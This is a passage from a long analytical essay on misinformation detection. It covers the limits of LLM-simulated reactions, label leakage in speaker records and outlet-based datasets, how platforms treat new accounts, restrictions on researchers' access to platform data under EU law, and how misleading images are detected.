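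The content methods did better than every method that used the first 10% of reactions, and nearly as well as the best method that used the first 30%. This supports the advice to rely on content when social cues are sparse. However, the spread-based methods used different text models, so adding the same early reactions to the best content method might still have helped. These percentages are also hard to translate into hours, because a platform does not know when a story has reached 10% of its eventual reactions.

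### Why simulated reactions cannot replace witnesses

A real passenger could have explained why the buses in Eric Tucker's post were in Austin, but a language model simulating a passenger could only guess. Its comments depend on the post, what it learned in training, and random choices during generation, and the random choices add no facts about the buses.

The data processing inequality expresses this limit mathematically. It holds that processing evidence cannot add information about the truth. If simulated reactions depend only on the text and on chance, then

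I(truth; simulated reactions) ≤ I(truth; text)

I(truth; simulated reactions | text) = 0

As before, I measures the reduction in uncertainty. The second line matters most for a detector that already reads the text. Among posts with the same text, simulated reactions are equally likely whether the posts are true or false, so their factor is 1.

Suppose 100 posts use the same wording about different groups of protesters arriving by bus, and 60 of the posts are false. Real drivers reply to 20 of the false posts, explaining who hired the bus, and no such correction appears under the true ones. A detector that reads the real replies can identify those 20 posts. If a language model writes doubting replies under 30% of the false posts, it will also write them under about 30% of the true ones, because the wording is the same. It may also invent a driver's reply, and a detector trained to treat such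 replies as reliable corrections could make more mistakes than with the text alone.

The best reply to this argument is that the inequality describes an ideal detector, which draws every possible conclusion from the text, while real detectors are much more limited. A small classifier may detect nothing odd in the story about Samsung paying a fine with 20 billion coins in 30 trucks. If a larger model writes a comment asking how the coins would fit, the classifier can use that objection. The comment adds no information about the event, but it makes the larger model's knowledge available to the smaller one.

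This could explain why simulated reactions help even though they contain no testimony. If so, asking the larger model for a verdict or a list of objections, without inventing any users, would be simpler and might work just as well. AVOID outperforms several detectors that use language models in other ways, but Gu and colleagues do not compare it with the same model, DeepSeek-V3, judging each article directly with the same fact-checking tools.

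Those tools also mean that the inequality does not fully apply to AVOID. A verifier that searches for evidence may find information that is in neither the post nor the model. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the verifiers, so part of AVOID's gain may come from checking claims. That part would be evidence that search helps, not that simulated social cues do.

Wang and colleagues found that generated comments usually helped more than real ones on two Twitter datasets. Since the generated comments could not include testimony, this suggests that the detectors were getting little testimony from the real comments either. The paper's examples of real comments are mostly opinions and jokes. Style also mattered, since adding more real comments lowered performance when a language model had made them more formal or playful while keeping their meaning.

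Generated comments can also introduce errors. Under a tweet about a child celebrating a basket by LeBron James, CameRED wrote that James was "still a rookie". The paper presents this as an example of the model's knowledge, but James had been in the NBA for more than a decade.

Simulated comments can be realistic without being informative. In AVOID's simulations of political stories, 31.5% of comments were negative, compared with 36.1% of real ones, and the simulated cascades were nearly as deep as real cascades. These averages don't show whether the reactions to a particular article were accurate. Wan and colleagues found that removing most of the simulated comments at test time barely changed *DELL*'s score on LLM-mis. They interpret this as robustness, but it may also mean that the comments contributed little on that dataset.

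The age of the test articles is another problem. FakeNewsNet dates from 2018, years before DeepSeek-V3, so the model's training data may include the fact-checks. That could make its simulated users seem perceptive about old stories, but it would not help them with a post about something that happened an hour ago. A convincing test would use only stories newer than the model.

### Real reactions to earlier copies

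A new post may repeat an old claim that people have already reacted to elsewhere. Unlike simulated reactions, these real reactions can include a witness's account or a correction with sources.

Arora and colleagues tested this by looking for Bluesky posts that matched corrected claims from X. They started with 340 claims that had received helpful notes and found at least one Bluesky match for 140 of them. Of the 916 matching posts, 438 appeared after the note on X was available, so Bluesky could have shown a correction as soon as those posts went up. For the other 478, the median wait for a note was about half a day. The researchers excluded claims that relied on images or video, and these proportions depend on the two weeks of Bluesky posts they searched.

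The automatic system first looks for posts that resemble any corrected claim. It then selects the three most similar claims, and a language model decides whether each note applies. The system found 70.1% of the known matches. In a separate test, 72.6% of its proposed matches were correct, so more than a quarter of its corrections would have appeared under the wrong posts.

One error involved a post saying that "that guy" was only sorry because he got caught. The system attached a note about a particular celebrity's apology, although the post did not identify anyone. A platform could reduce such errors by sending matched posts to a reviewer instead of displaying the note automatically. If nobody has made a claim before, the detector has nothing to match it to and can use only the content, the author's account and whatever a search finds.

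## New accounts and unknown sources

A post can collect useful reactions within hours, but an account takes much longer to build a track record. It has to post repeatedly, and someone has to check enough of its posts to show how often they are false. Fact-checkers take days to check a claim and never look at most posts, so an account can be active for years without a track record.

A detector that registers only "no record" treats three different cases alike:

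- A new account has no history at all. Its age is available, but there are no earlier posts to examine.
- An old account with little activity has a few posts and perhaps some long-standing contacts. Its record is sparse, and may stay sparse for as long as the account exists.
- A website that no rating service has assessed may have published thousands of articles. The evidence exists, but nobody has turned it into a rating.

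A platform can assess an unrated website by having someone read a sample of its articles, but it can't do this for an account created that morning.

### Speaker records in LIAR

Wang gives five counts of PolitiFact ratings for each speaker in the LIAR dataset, one for each rating except "true". Mitt Romney has 19 ratings of "pants on fire", 32 of "false", 34 of "barely true", 58 of "half true" and 33 of "mostly true".

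These counts include the current statement, and Wang warns users to subtract it. For Romney, one rating out of 176 hardly matters. For a speaker with only one rating, it gives away the answer:

| First-time speaker's statement | Counts before subtraction | Counts after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mostly true | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| True | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

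The leak is therefore worst for speakers who should have no record. A developer who forgets the subtraction could wrongly conclude that the program judges newcomers very well.

Even after the subtraction, five zeros can mean either that PolitiFact has never rated the speaker before or that all of the speaker's earlier ratings were "true". In *Speaker2Credit*, Kirilin and Strube (2018) supply the missing count of "true" ratings, which distinguishes the two cases. However, their file has no dates, so a speaker's record may include ratings that PolitiFact issued after the current statement.

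Some speaker records in LIAR don't belong to a person. One of Wang's examples, a false claim about food stamps, lists "Facebook posts" as the speaker. A first-time poster filed under that name would therefore have a record based on ratings of other people's posts.

Later results with these counts are hard to interpret. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, reports a perfect ROC AUC of 1.000 for a simple classifier with four wording and speaker features, and attributes it to leakage from the speaker counts. Including the current statement in the counts probably can't explain a perfect score. Romney has 85 ratings of "barely true" or worse and 91 of "half true" or "mostly true". If all of these statements have the same five counts, the counts can't separate the two groups, so the label may have reached the classifier more directly.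 Madhyastha's own model scored 0.930, but it also uses the counts, so that figure may be too high as well.

In Wang's original tests, adding the counts to a text model lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 24.1%, or about 37 fewer correct classifications. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) cites later studies in which the counts significantly improved performance. A speaker's past accuracy may help predict whether a new statement is true, but the leak would produce the same improvement.

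The same paper points out that a speaker's record depends on which statements fact-checkers choose to check. A speaker might make a few controversial false statements and many unremarkable true ones, and the record would include only the false ones. The paper also warns that such records may be unusable for speakers who are not famous, including new accounts, and may raise ethical problems.

### How websites get their ratings

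Rating services assess a publisher as a whole and can consider its ownership and funding, its political bias, how it uses sources and how often it has published falsehoods. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the volunteer-run site that also supplied the political labels for TriFN. They cite several studies in which the site's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

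A rating describes what a publisher usually does, so it can be wrong about a particular article. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, cite a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate and resembled the BBC's coverage, but it counts as unreliable in the dataset because the Daily Mail has a low rating.

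Ratings can cover most of the links people share and still miss most websites. For example, just twenty sites were behind most of the low-credibility vaccine links on Twitter. But that count of links leaves out any site that nobody had yet classed as low-credibility, so it can't be used to estimate how much misinformation comes from unrated sites. Verhoeven and colleagues' collection has 4.2 million articles, but they come from only 488 publishers. A list of that size could easily omit a small town's newspaper or a month-old website.

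### Detectors that learn to recognise the outlet

Many datasets give every article its publisher's rating. This makes it easy to label millions of articles, but a program can then score well by recognising the publisher's style, without learning to tell false articles from true ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on a collection in which half the articles came from unreliable outlets. When they split the articles at random, so that the same outlets appeared in training and testing, accuracy was 96.9%. When they tested on outlets the model had not seen, accuracy averaged 80.4% and ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on the outlets chosen.

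They then shuffled the labels among the outlets, so the labels were unrelated to reliability. With a random split, the model still gave 95.0% of articles their assigned label. It could only have done this by learning each outlet's label, so its original accuracy of 96.9% is very weak evidence that it had learned anything about reliability.

Removing the obvious clues does not solve the problem. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular dataset in which all the true articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from other outlets. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the true articles and almost none of the fake ones. Verma removed the name, the subject categories and duplicate articles, and a simple word-based classifier still had an F1 of 0.98. It scored 0.93 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words, apparently because the house style is present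 throughout the text.

Three classifiers trained on this dataset did barely better than guessing when Verma tested them on LIAR, with ROC AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. LIAR contains short statements instead of articles, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

Training on a more varied set of publishers may help detectors judge unfamiliar sites. Verhoeven and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The score fell from 0.48 on familiar publishers to 0.37 on those with the fewest articles, which were held out of training. It fell much more, from 0.56 to 0.19, when they trained on left-leaning and centrist publishers and tested on right-leaning ones. A detector may therefore be much less reliable on an unknown site whose politics differ from those in its training data.

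These results weaken Gong and colleagues' advice to rely on content when a source is unverified. A platform can look up a rated outlet on a list, so it needs a detector mainly for unrated outlets, where a text model trained this way does worst. The model's "content" score is partly based on cues to the source. Checking the article's claims against outside evidence avoids this problem, if such evidence can be found.

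### Smoothing a short record

Suppose that fact-checkers have examined two posts from an account and found one of them false. The raw rate is 50%, but few people would expect half of the account's future posts to be false. Smoothing pulls such a rate towards the average for all accounts:

estimate = (false posts + *k* × average) / (checked posts + *k*)

The number *k* sets the strength of the pull. With an average of 10% and *k* = 10, the calculation adds ten hypothetical posts, one of them false, to every account's record. The estimate for this account is (1 + 1) / (2 + 10), or about 17%.

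| Checked posts | False posts | Raw rate | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 37% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 48% |

The difference matters when a detector combines the record with other cues. If the text of a new post triples the odds of falsehood, the estimated probability that the post is false is 75% with the raw rate and 37.5% with the smoothed rate. A developer can choose *k* by testing which value best predicts accounts' later posts. If accounts differ greatly in reliability, a small *k* will work best, because even a short record is informative.

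The value the formula pulls towards matters just as much. Madhyastha blends a speaker's record with an even chance of truth and falsehood, to imitate how readers simplify what they remember about a source. On LIAR, removing most of this blending lowered the correlation between the model's estimates and the correct labels from 0.526 to 0.462, so some smoothing seems to help. An even chance is reasonable for LIAR, where 40% to 50% of the statements count as false. In a feed where 10% of posts are false, the same default would make a newcomer's estimated chance of posting a falsehood five times the average user's.

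Smoothing corrects for small numbers but not for biased selection. If the account has published 200 posts and fact-checkers examined only the two that looked suspicious, even 17% may be much too high.

### Borrowing from other users

A detector can also estimate an account's reliability from the accounts it interacts with. Siddique and colleagues do this in Twitter discussions about COVID-19, where their program tries to identify users who spread misinformation rather than judge individual posts. It examines everyone within three steps of a user in a network of replies, mentions and retweets. It also measures activity patterns, such as bursts of posting and the share of reposts.

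In the first of ten time periods, an earlier method found none of the spreaders, while the new program found 28.6% without the activity patterns and 42.9% with them. Those percentages equal two and three out of seven, so the test may have included as few as seven spreaders. The results by period also leave out false alarms, which matter most to honest newcomers.

In a larger test, the researchers trained the program on users who joined the discussion early and tested it on those who joined last. It found 84% of the spreaders, and 69% of the users it flagged were spreaders. If spreaders made up about 24% of the test group, as they did in the whole dataset, the program wrongly flagged about 12% of the users who weren't spreaders.

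Someone who joins a discussion late may have had a Twitter account for ten years, so this test is closer to an old account with little relevant activity than to a new account. An account opened this morning has no pattern of activity and no contacts whose information a detector could use instead.

### Language-model profiles for unseen subjects

A familiar user can also lack a relevant record, for example when someone who has only ever shared political news starts sharing stories about a new disease. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, use a language model to describe such users in terms that might apply to any subject:

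1. The model summarises the articles a user has shared, including their tone, logic and apparent credibility.
2. From a written profile of the user, which covers preferences and whether the user tends to debunk stories or spread spam, it predicts which articles the user would repost.
3. It compares the predictions with the user's real reposts and revises the profile until they agree.
4. It predicts how the user would react to similar articles and writes comments in the user's style.

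A neural network then combines this material with the real articles, shares and comments. The researchers trained it on two subjects and tested it on a third. The table shows F1:

| Test subject | Best rival, subject unseen | With profiles, subject unseen | With profiles, subject in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75.9 | 78.0 | 96.5 |
| Entertainment | 71.7 | 73.3 | 89.1 |
| COVID-19 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 92.3 |

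The method scores about two points higher than the best competing method, but it still scores 16 to 19 points lower on an unseen subject than on one included in its training. It also depends on users who appear in more than one subject, and Yang and colleagues leave the case without such users to future work. It can therefore help when a known user moves to a new subject, but not when an account is new and has no history from which to build a profile.

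### Newness as a warning sign

The average rate may be wrong for newcomers, because newness could itself be evidence of deception. Platforms suspend accounts that spread falsehoods, and the people behind them may open new ones. Someone who plans to deceive also has little reason to risk an account with a good reputation.

People who spread false news had newer accounts in one Twitter collection but older ones in FakeNewsNet, so the data don't settle whether newer accounts are more likely to spread it. Both results concern people who spread stories, so they don't show how often an account's first post is false. Datasets may also lack the worst new accounts, because platforms often suspend them before researchers collect the data.

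Suppose, though, that newness is a warning sign. Say that 10,000 of 100,000 posts are false, and that new accounts write 4% of the false posts and 2% of the true ones. New accounts then write 400 false posts and 1,800 true ones, so a post from a new account has an 18% chance of being false, nearly twice the 10% average. But a platform that blocked all new accounts would remove 1,800 true posts and still miss 96% of the false ones.

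A more careful platform might combine newness with wording and flag posts above 30%. Say that alarming wording appears in 30% of false posts and 10% of true ones, for new and established accounts alike:

| Author | False posts with alarming wording | True posts with alarming wording | Chance of falsehood | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account | 120 | 180 | 40% | Yes |
| Established account | 2,880 | 8,820 | 25% | No |

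The platform flags 300 posts, and 180 of them are true. One in ten honest posts from newcomers gets a flag, while established users are not flagged for writing the same way. The probabilities are correct given these assumptions, but all the false alarms fall on newcomers.

### An eyewitness, a local newspaper and a throwaway account

Suppose a woman sees an explosion and joins a platform to report it. Her new account has no followers or record, and her wording is alarming because she is frightened. The platform in this example gives her post a 40% chance of being false. Someone else opens a throwaway account to report an explosion that never happened, and copies the calm style of a news report. The account cues are identical, but the neutral wording lowers the estimate to about 15%, so the platform flags the true post and not the false one.

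Neither of these two people has an account history, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart. The reader could instead find a second independent witness, call the fire service or check where she took her photograph.

A small local newspaper is in a better position. It may have published for decades and be unrated because it is obscure, so a detector should not treat its missing rating as evidence that it is new. Zhou and colleagues found that combining a text model's verdicts on a site's articles worked worse for sites with fewer than 100 articles, but a long-established paper has plenty. A reviewer could check 50 of them and give the paper a useful record within days. If one was false, the smoothed rate would be (1 + 1) / (50 + 10), or about 3%. Checking may take telephone calls, because a local paper is often the only outlet to have covered a council meeting.

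Newness is most useful for catching careless operators who use throwaway accounts. A patient operator can open accounts a year in advance or buy old ones, while an eyewitness with a new account can't make it older. This is a good reason to use newness to decide which posts a person should check first, rather than to limit their reach automatically. In the example, reviewers would have to clear 180 true posts to find 120 false ones. That is a lot of work, but the witness's report could stay up while they checked it.

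## Social data that exist but cannot be seen

An account with ten years of posts on a platform's servers can look new to a detector outside the company, so whether a social cue is absent depends on what data the detector can access. Twitter had the full record of how Eric Tucker's post about the buses spread. With the same invented factors as before, the platform's own detector would put such a post at 62.5%, while an outsider with only the text would put it at 25%.

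If the platform withholds the data for every post, the outsider is right to give the missing cues a factor of 1, because the policy doesn't depend on whether a particular post is true. Data missing only for some posts are harder to interpret, because an author's choice to hide a like count or a moderator's choice to remove a post may be a clue to whether the post is true.

| Evidence | Platform | Approved researcher | Fact-checker | Ordinary user |
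|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | All | Many, after a delay | Those they find or receive | Those in their feed or searches |
| Likes and views | Current | Sometimes days old | Current, unless hidden | Current, unless hidden |
| Who saw a post | Yes | Only with special permission | No | No |
| Deleted posts | Possibly, for a time | No | Only in their own copies | No |
| Encrypted messages | No | No | Those people forward to them | Those in their own chats |

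An ordinary user's browser can receive more data about a post than an approved researcher does. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, counted 236 data fields that Instagram sent to the browser for one post. Meta's research interface returned 100 of them, and its simpler search page returned 14. Many of the missing fields are probably irrelevant to misinformation, but some have names suggesting that they record fact-checks, content warnings or limits on sharing.

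### The end of open access

Much of the research on social cues dates from a time when academics could download tweets, replies and profiles through a free research API, an interface that lets a program request data. Twitter withdrew the API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). *Access Denied* (Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 51% of 222 researchers had avoided certain large platforms because they couldn't get the data.

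Meta now lets approved researchers search the Meta Content Library in a controlled environment. To find out what such research tools leave out, Bekavac and Mayer set up an artificial account that browsed political content on Instagram before the 2024 US election, and another that did so on TikTok around the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 recommended posts and compared them with what the research tools offered.

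Meta's main restriction was a minimum number of followers, which it has lowered twice:

| Minimum followers | In force from | Instagram posts from smaller accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 11 November 2024 | 11.5% |
| 100 | 10 November 2025 | 2.5% |

The study's main figure for Instagram, that researchers can access only about half of the posts, is out of date because it matches the oldest threshold. The current threshold excludes about one post in 40, but it would still exclude someone like Tucker, who had about 40 followers.

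On TikTok, researchers could access about 75% of the posts. By early March 2025, only 77% were still online, so most of the posts they could not access were probably no longer on TikTok.

Delays are a bigger problem for early detection. A new TikTok video can take 48 hours to appear in the research interface, and posts from a new Instagram or Facebook account can take four days to reach Meta's library. If reposts have a half-life of 6.25 hours, as on X, more than 99% of them happen within 48 hours. TikTok's view and follower counts can also be up to ten days old. Outside researchers therefore have the least data on new posts and new accounts, for which evidence is already scarce.

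Download limits restrict the use of comments, the social cue with the best evidence behind it. Meta allows downloads of 500,000 comments a week. The most discussed post in Bekavac and Mayer's data had about 3.2 million comments, which would take more than six weeks to download.

Researchers also have difficulty matching fact-checkers' verdicts to the posts. Meta's library uses its own identifiers, so a researcher with a fact-checker's list of false Instagram posts can't look them up by web address. Meta also forbids researchers from linking its data to outside datasets, presumably including fact-checks, without written approval.

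### Requests under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with more than 45 million EU users. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. Article 40 of the act has separate procedures for public and non-public data.

For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12). *Puppets or partners?* (2026) says this provision has been in force since 2023, but *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) dates it to August 2024. *Open Sesame?* also reports that TikTok's acceptance rate rose from 34% in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's from 33% to 61%. In a small, unrepresentative set of reports from applicants, decisions took an average of 69 days at X, 32 at TikTok and 13 at YouTube.

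Approval does not guarantee usable data. Klinger and colleagues note that platforms must provide public data in real time, which is hard to reconcile with TikTok's 48-hour delay. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). In December it fined X €120 million, partly for breaching the same duty. The commitments it accepted from Meta in November 2026 concern reports of illegal content and users' complaints, not researcher access.

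Non-public data include records of which posts people saw. A researcher who wants them applies to a national regulator under Article 40(4), and the regulator requests the data from the platform if it approves. Ireland's regulator makes the final decision for most large platforms, because they have their European headquarters there. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists its seven conditions:

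- affiliation with a research organisation
- independence from commercial interests
- disclosure of funding
- adequate data security
- a request that is necessary and proportionate
- a focus on systemic risks in the EU
- free publication of the results.

The application portal opened in October 2025. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. In September they still had not approved any, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

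In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) draw lessons for other applicants from the rejection of their own data request. Some rejections may be due to inexperience on both sides, but the procedure itself is also an obstacle, because researchers must specify the data they need and justify the request as proportionate, often without knowing what the platform holds. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Klinger and colleagues found that only a few contain meaningful information. Researchers must also secure funding before they apply, but funders often want proof of data access first.

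Article 40 provides data for research on systemic risks, so even a successful request would not give a fact-checker a live detector. A company that sells a detection service would fail the condition on commercial independence. Researchers outside the EU may apply, but only to study risks within it. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to studying misinformation and other harms (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

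### The platforms' reasons

The platforms' main argument is privacy. Klinger and colleagues point out that even a politician's public post can show identifiable people or reveal someone's religious beliefs. TikTok argues that relaxing its safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the access rules.

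Platforms also argued that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. In one well-known case, data that an academic's personality quiz collected on tens of millions of Facebook users ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the platforms regularly sell data to paying customers, which makes their argument less convincing. Bruns records this inconsistency in the notes on Weller's talk.

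I find the privacy argument strong for some social cues and weak for others. A list of everyone who shared a story, with their earlier posts, could expose people's politics or health, but sharers' histories are also among the more useful cues. A post's total views reveal very little about any individual, so privacy doesn't justify providing a total that is ten days old.

### Encrypted messages and tip lines

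WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read its messages. Article 40 applies to WhatsApp, but the company can't hand over messages it can't read. No public record shows how a rumour moved from one family group to the next.

A message can carry a little information about its own spread. WhatsApp marks a message as "forwarded many times" after a chain of at least five forwards. A recipient can infer from the label that the message probably did not come from a friend's own experience, but cannot tell who wrote it or how many people received it.

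Fact-checkers partly fill this gap with tip lines, which are phone numbers or accounts where people can forward suspicious messages. A program compares each message with claims that fact-checkers have already judged. If it finds a match, it can send back the verdict. If not, a person may investigate. The fact-checker gets the text, image or recording, but usually not who created it or what route it took, so the detector has to rely mainly on content and outside evidence.

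The number of tips is a poor measure of how far a message has spread. Suppose one false message reaches a million people who mostly believe it, and one in 10,000 sends it to a tip line. Another reaches only 20,000 people, but they are more sceptical and one in 100 sends it in. The tip line receives 100 copies of the first message and 200 of the second. Like user flags, tips show that someone had doubts, so a rumour that everyone believes may produce none.

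Researchers can also join groups that publish their invitation links. These groups provide real data on how messages spread, but people may behave differently in a group open to strangers than in a private chat with relatives.

### Hidden likes and dislikes

Instagram lets users hide the like counts on their posts. YouTube hid public dislike counts in 2021, though creators can still see their own. In 2024, X began hiding who liked a post from everyone except its author, but it still shows the number of likes.

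Hiding like counts probably does a detector little harm, because they seem to add very little to a good text model. Knowing who liked a post might be more useful, for the same reason that knowing who shared it is, though X still shows who reposted it. A dislike could mean that a viewer doubted a video or that they hated the music.

As with missing sharers, a developer should not record a hidden count as zero.

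### Deleted posts and shrinking datasets

Bekavac and Mayer also measured how quickly posts disappear. Of the TikTok posts they had collected, 82.3% were still online on 17 February 2025 and 76.7% on 4 March. Roughly a third to two fifths of the missing posts had already been played more than 100,000 times.

At the last check, 53.6% of political posts were online, compared with 79.2% of the others. These rates imply that about one post in ten was political, so the 53.6% comes from a fairly small group. Some political posts may have disappeared because the election was over. The study did not check which posts were false.

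If false posts disappeared at the political rate (about 46%) and true posts at the other rate (about 21%), a collection of 100 false and 900 true posts would shrink to about 54 false and 712 true. The share of false posts would fall from 10% to 7%, and the remaining false posts might well be the less blatant ones.

Researchers can't always keep copies of data that later become unavailable. TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available. Meta sends them lists of posts to delete. These rules protect people who regret a post, but they also prevent other teams from repeating a study on exactly the same data.

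Old Twitter datasets have a similar problem. FakeNewsNet distributes tweet IDs, so each new user has to download the tweets from the platform. Tweets that people or the platform have deleted since 2018 can no longer be downloaded, so two teams that report results on FakeNewsNet may have used different tweets.

Account suspensions can make a social cue look weaker than it was. Suppose ten accounts shared a false story. Six of them had a record in which 80% of past shares were false, and the other four had a record of 10%, so the average was 52%. If the platform suspends five of the six unreliable accounts, the average among the remaining sharers falls to 24%. A detector that worked well when the story appeared would seem much worse on the remaining data.

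The gaps can also make a detector look better than it is. It might learn that stories with many missing sharers tend to be false. It would then be relying on account suspensions that happened after the story spread, which nobody could have known about in the first hour.

### Old results on current platforms

The main tests of whether social cues add information beyond the text use Twitter and Weibo posts from 2020 or earlier. Their results may not apply to feeds that depend less on whom people follow. Almost half of the posts that Instagram recommended to Bekavac and Mayer's account came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. If an algorithm shows a video directly to a million people, there may be no chain of reshares to analyse, and the author's follower count may be a poor indicator of the video's reach.

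The platforms could test this with their own records. Outsiders have difficulty taking even a basic precaution. Savatteri and colleagues wanted to exclude engagement that came too late to help an early detector, but concluded that current API limits make this hard.

Alternatively, researchers can save posts as they appear in a feed, as Bekavac and Mayer did. Their accounts took more than 200 hours of browsing to collect about 4,000 posts, and a feed does not show everyone who shared a post. Bluesky is better suited to this work because any program can record its public posts, likes and reposts as they happen. Researchers could use it to test how much each hour of reactions improves detection over the text alone, although the results might differ on TikTok or Facebook.

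## Short texts, images and memes

One misleading post on X pairs the words "Are you awake yet?" with a picture of an iceberg melting in the ocean, presented as a science lesson for people at a global warming conference. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of how images mislead. The words make no claim, and the picture only implies one, presumably that melting ice can't raise sea levels. That is nearly right for floating ice, which already displaces its own weight in water, but wrong for ice on land.

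Content is thin when a text has too few words to show a style, or when its meaning lies in an image or in the pairing of an image with a caption. Detectors measure style by counting features such as emotional words, so they need enough text to count. Twelve emotional words in a 400-word article give a rate of 3%, while one in a four-word caption gives 25%. Checking a claim can require much less text. A detector can check "The Queen has died", which is also four words, without measuring its style.

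### How little text is enough

Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, tested how much of a news article a detector needs. Their system, SLIM, fine-tunes the language model XLNet on selected parts of articles, such as the title or the names of people, places and organisations. They used ReCOVery, a collection of COVID-19 news from early 2020, and a second collection from around the 2016 US election. They measured text length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

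| Input | Average length, ReCOVery | Accuracy, ReCOVery | Accuracy, election news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | About 1,030 tokens | 95.6% | 97.6% |
| Names in the text | 88 tokens | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| Title | 16 tokens | 82.3% | 85.2% |
| Author's name | Not given | 77.0% | Not tested |
| None (most common label) | 0 | 65% | 52% |

The result for names can't come from understanding what the articles claim. A report that the US drug regulator had approved a vaccine and a report that it had rejected the same vaccine could contain the same names. A detector given only the names must assign both the same probability.

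The result for authors is even clearer, because an author's name contains no information about what a particular article claims. The detector has probably learned which names go with which label. ReCOVery's articles come from 60 publishers with extremely high or low credibility, so a reporter's name can identify the publisher. In the election collection, the fake articles came from one existing dataset and the real ones from outlets such as the New York Times and the Guardian. The name-swapping test in *LiveFact* would be a good way to check this.

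SLIM also provides little evidence about short posts. Its 88 tokens of names came from articles of about 1,000 tokens, whereas a 20-word post might contain one or two names. Titles are a fairer comparison, but they can also have a recognisable house style. On LIAR's short statements, which come from many speakers, Wang's text model was only about six percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

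### How images mislead

The largest survey of misleading images is *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak et al., 2024), led by Google researchers. It analysed 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. About 80% of recent claims depended on an image, video or recording. Video became more common than images in 2022, but the detailed results cover only images.

The most common method was to misdescribe what an image shows, often without changing the image. Images that display a false claim as text were the second most common, and altered and artificial images were the least common of the three main types. AI-generated images were very rare until early 2023 and then increased quickly, so their share is probably larger now.

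Text appeared in about 80% of the images. Most images with a false context had that context written on them. People who share such an image spread the false claim without having to type it.

More recently, Borenstein and colleagues studied posts in seven languages that X users had corrected with notes. AI-generated images were especially common in misinformation about technology and science, while vaccine misinformation often used images from news outlets. Images that gave a slanted version of the truth were among the most common types overall. Both studies cover only what fact-checkers or note writers chose to examine, so neither measures how common each type is in an ordinary feed.

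### Fabricated images

A detector can look for traces of editing in an image. A camera leaves a fairly consistent pattern of noise, and saving the file leaves a pattern of compression. A pasted object may disturb both patterns. Image generators leave other traces, which a program can learn to recognize from examples.

Dufour and colleagues explain that resizing or compressing an image can weaken these traces, and that photographing a screen can destroy them. The new photograph comes from a camera, so its noise looks natural even if the picture on the screen is fake.

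Reverse image search, which looks for copies of an image on the web, can find the original of an altered photograph. In one example from the survey, someone had added a shark to a picture of a flooded subway. An AI-generated image has no original to find. The share of fact-checks that showed an original fell in 2023, as AI-generated images became more common.

An AI-generated image does not settle whether a post is false, since a true report may use one as an illustration and a false report may use a genuine photograph. In a 2024 contest at Penn State, participants used language models to write 252 fake news stories, 63 of them with images. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two AI models could identify the fakes. GPT-4o recognised 65% of the stories with images and 59% of those without, while Gemini 1.5 Flash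 recognised 63% and 68% respectively. Gemini recognised 9 of the 12 stories with AI-generated images, but 12 stories are too few to show much, and both models are now old.

### Old photographs with new captions

A photograph of convicted criminals at a 2004 sentencing rally in Wenzhou circulated online with the false claim that it showed 26 corrupt politicians in China shortly before their execution. The photograph was unaltered, so there were no traces of editing to find.

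One way to check a caption is to compare it with the image. A model called CLIP turns the image into a vector **a** and the caption into a vector **b**, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For each batch of *N* images with their captions, CLIP's training raises the similarity of the *N* correct pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* incorrect ones. A caption about a football match under a picture of a flood should therefore get a low score.

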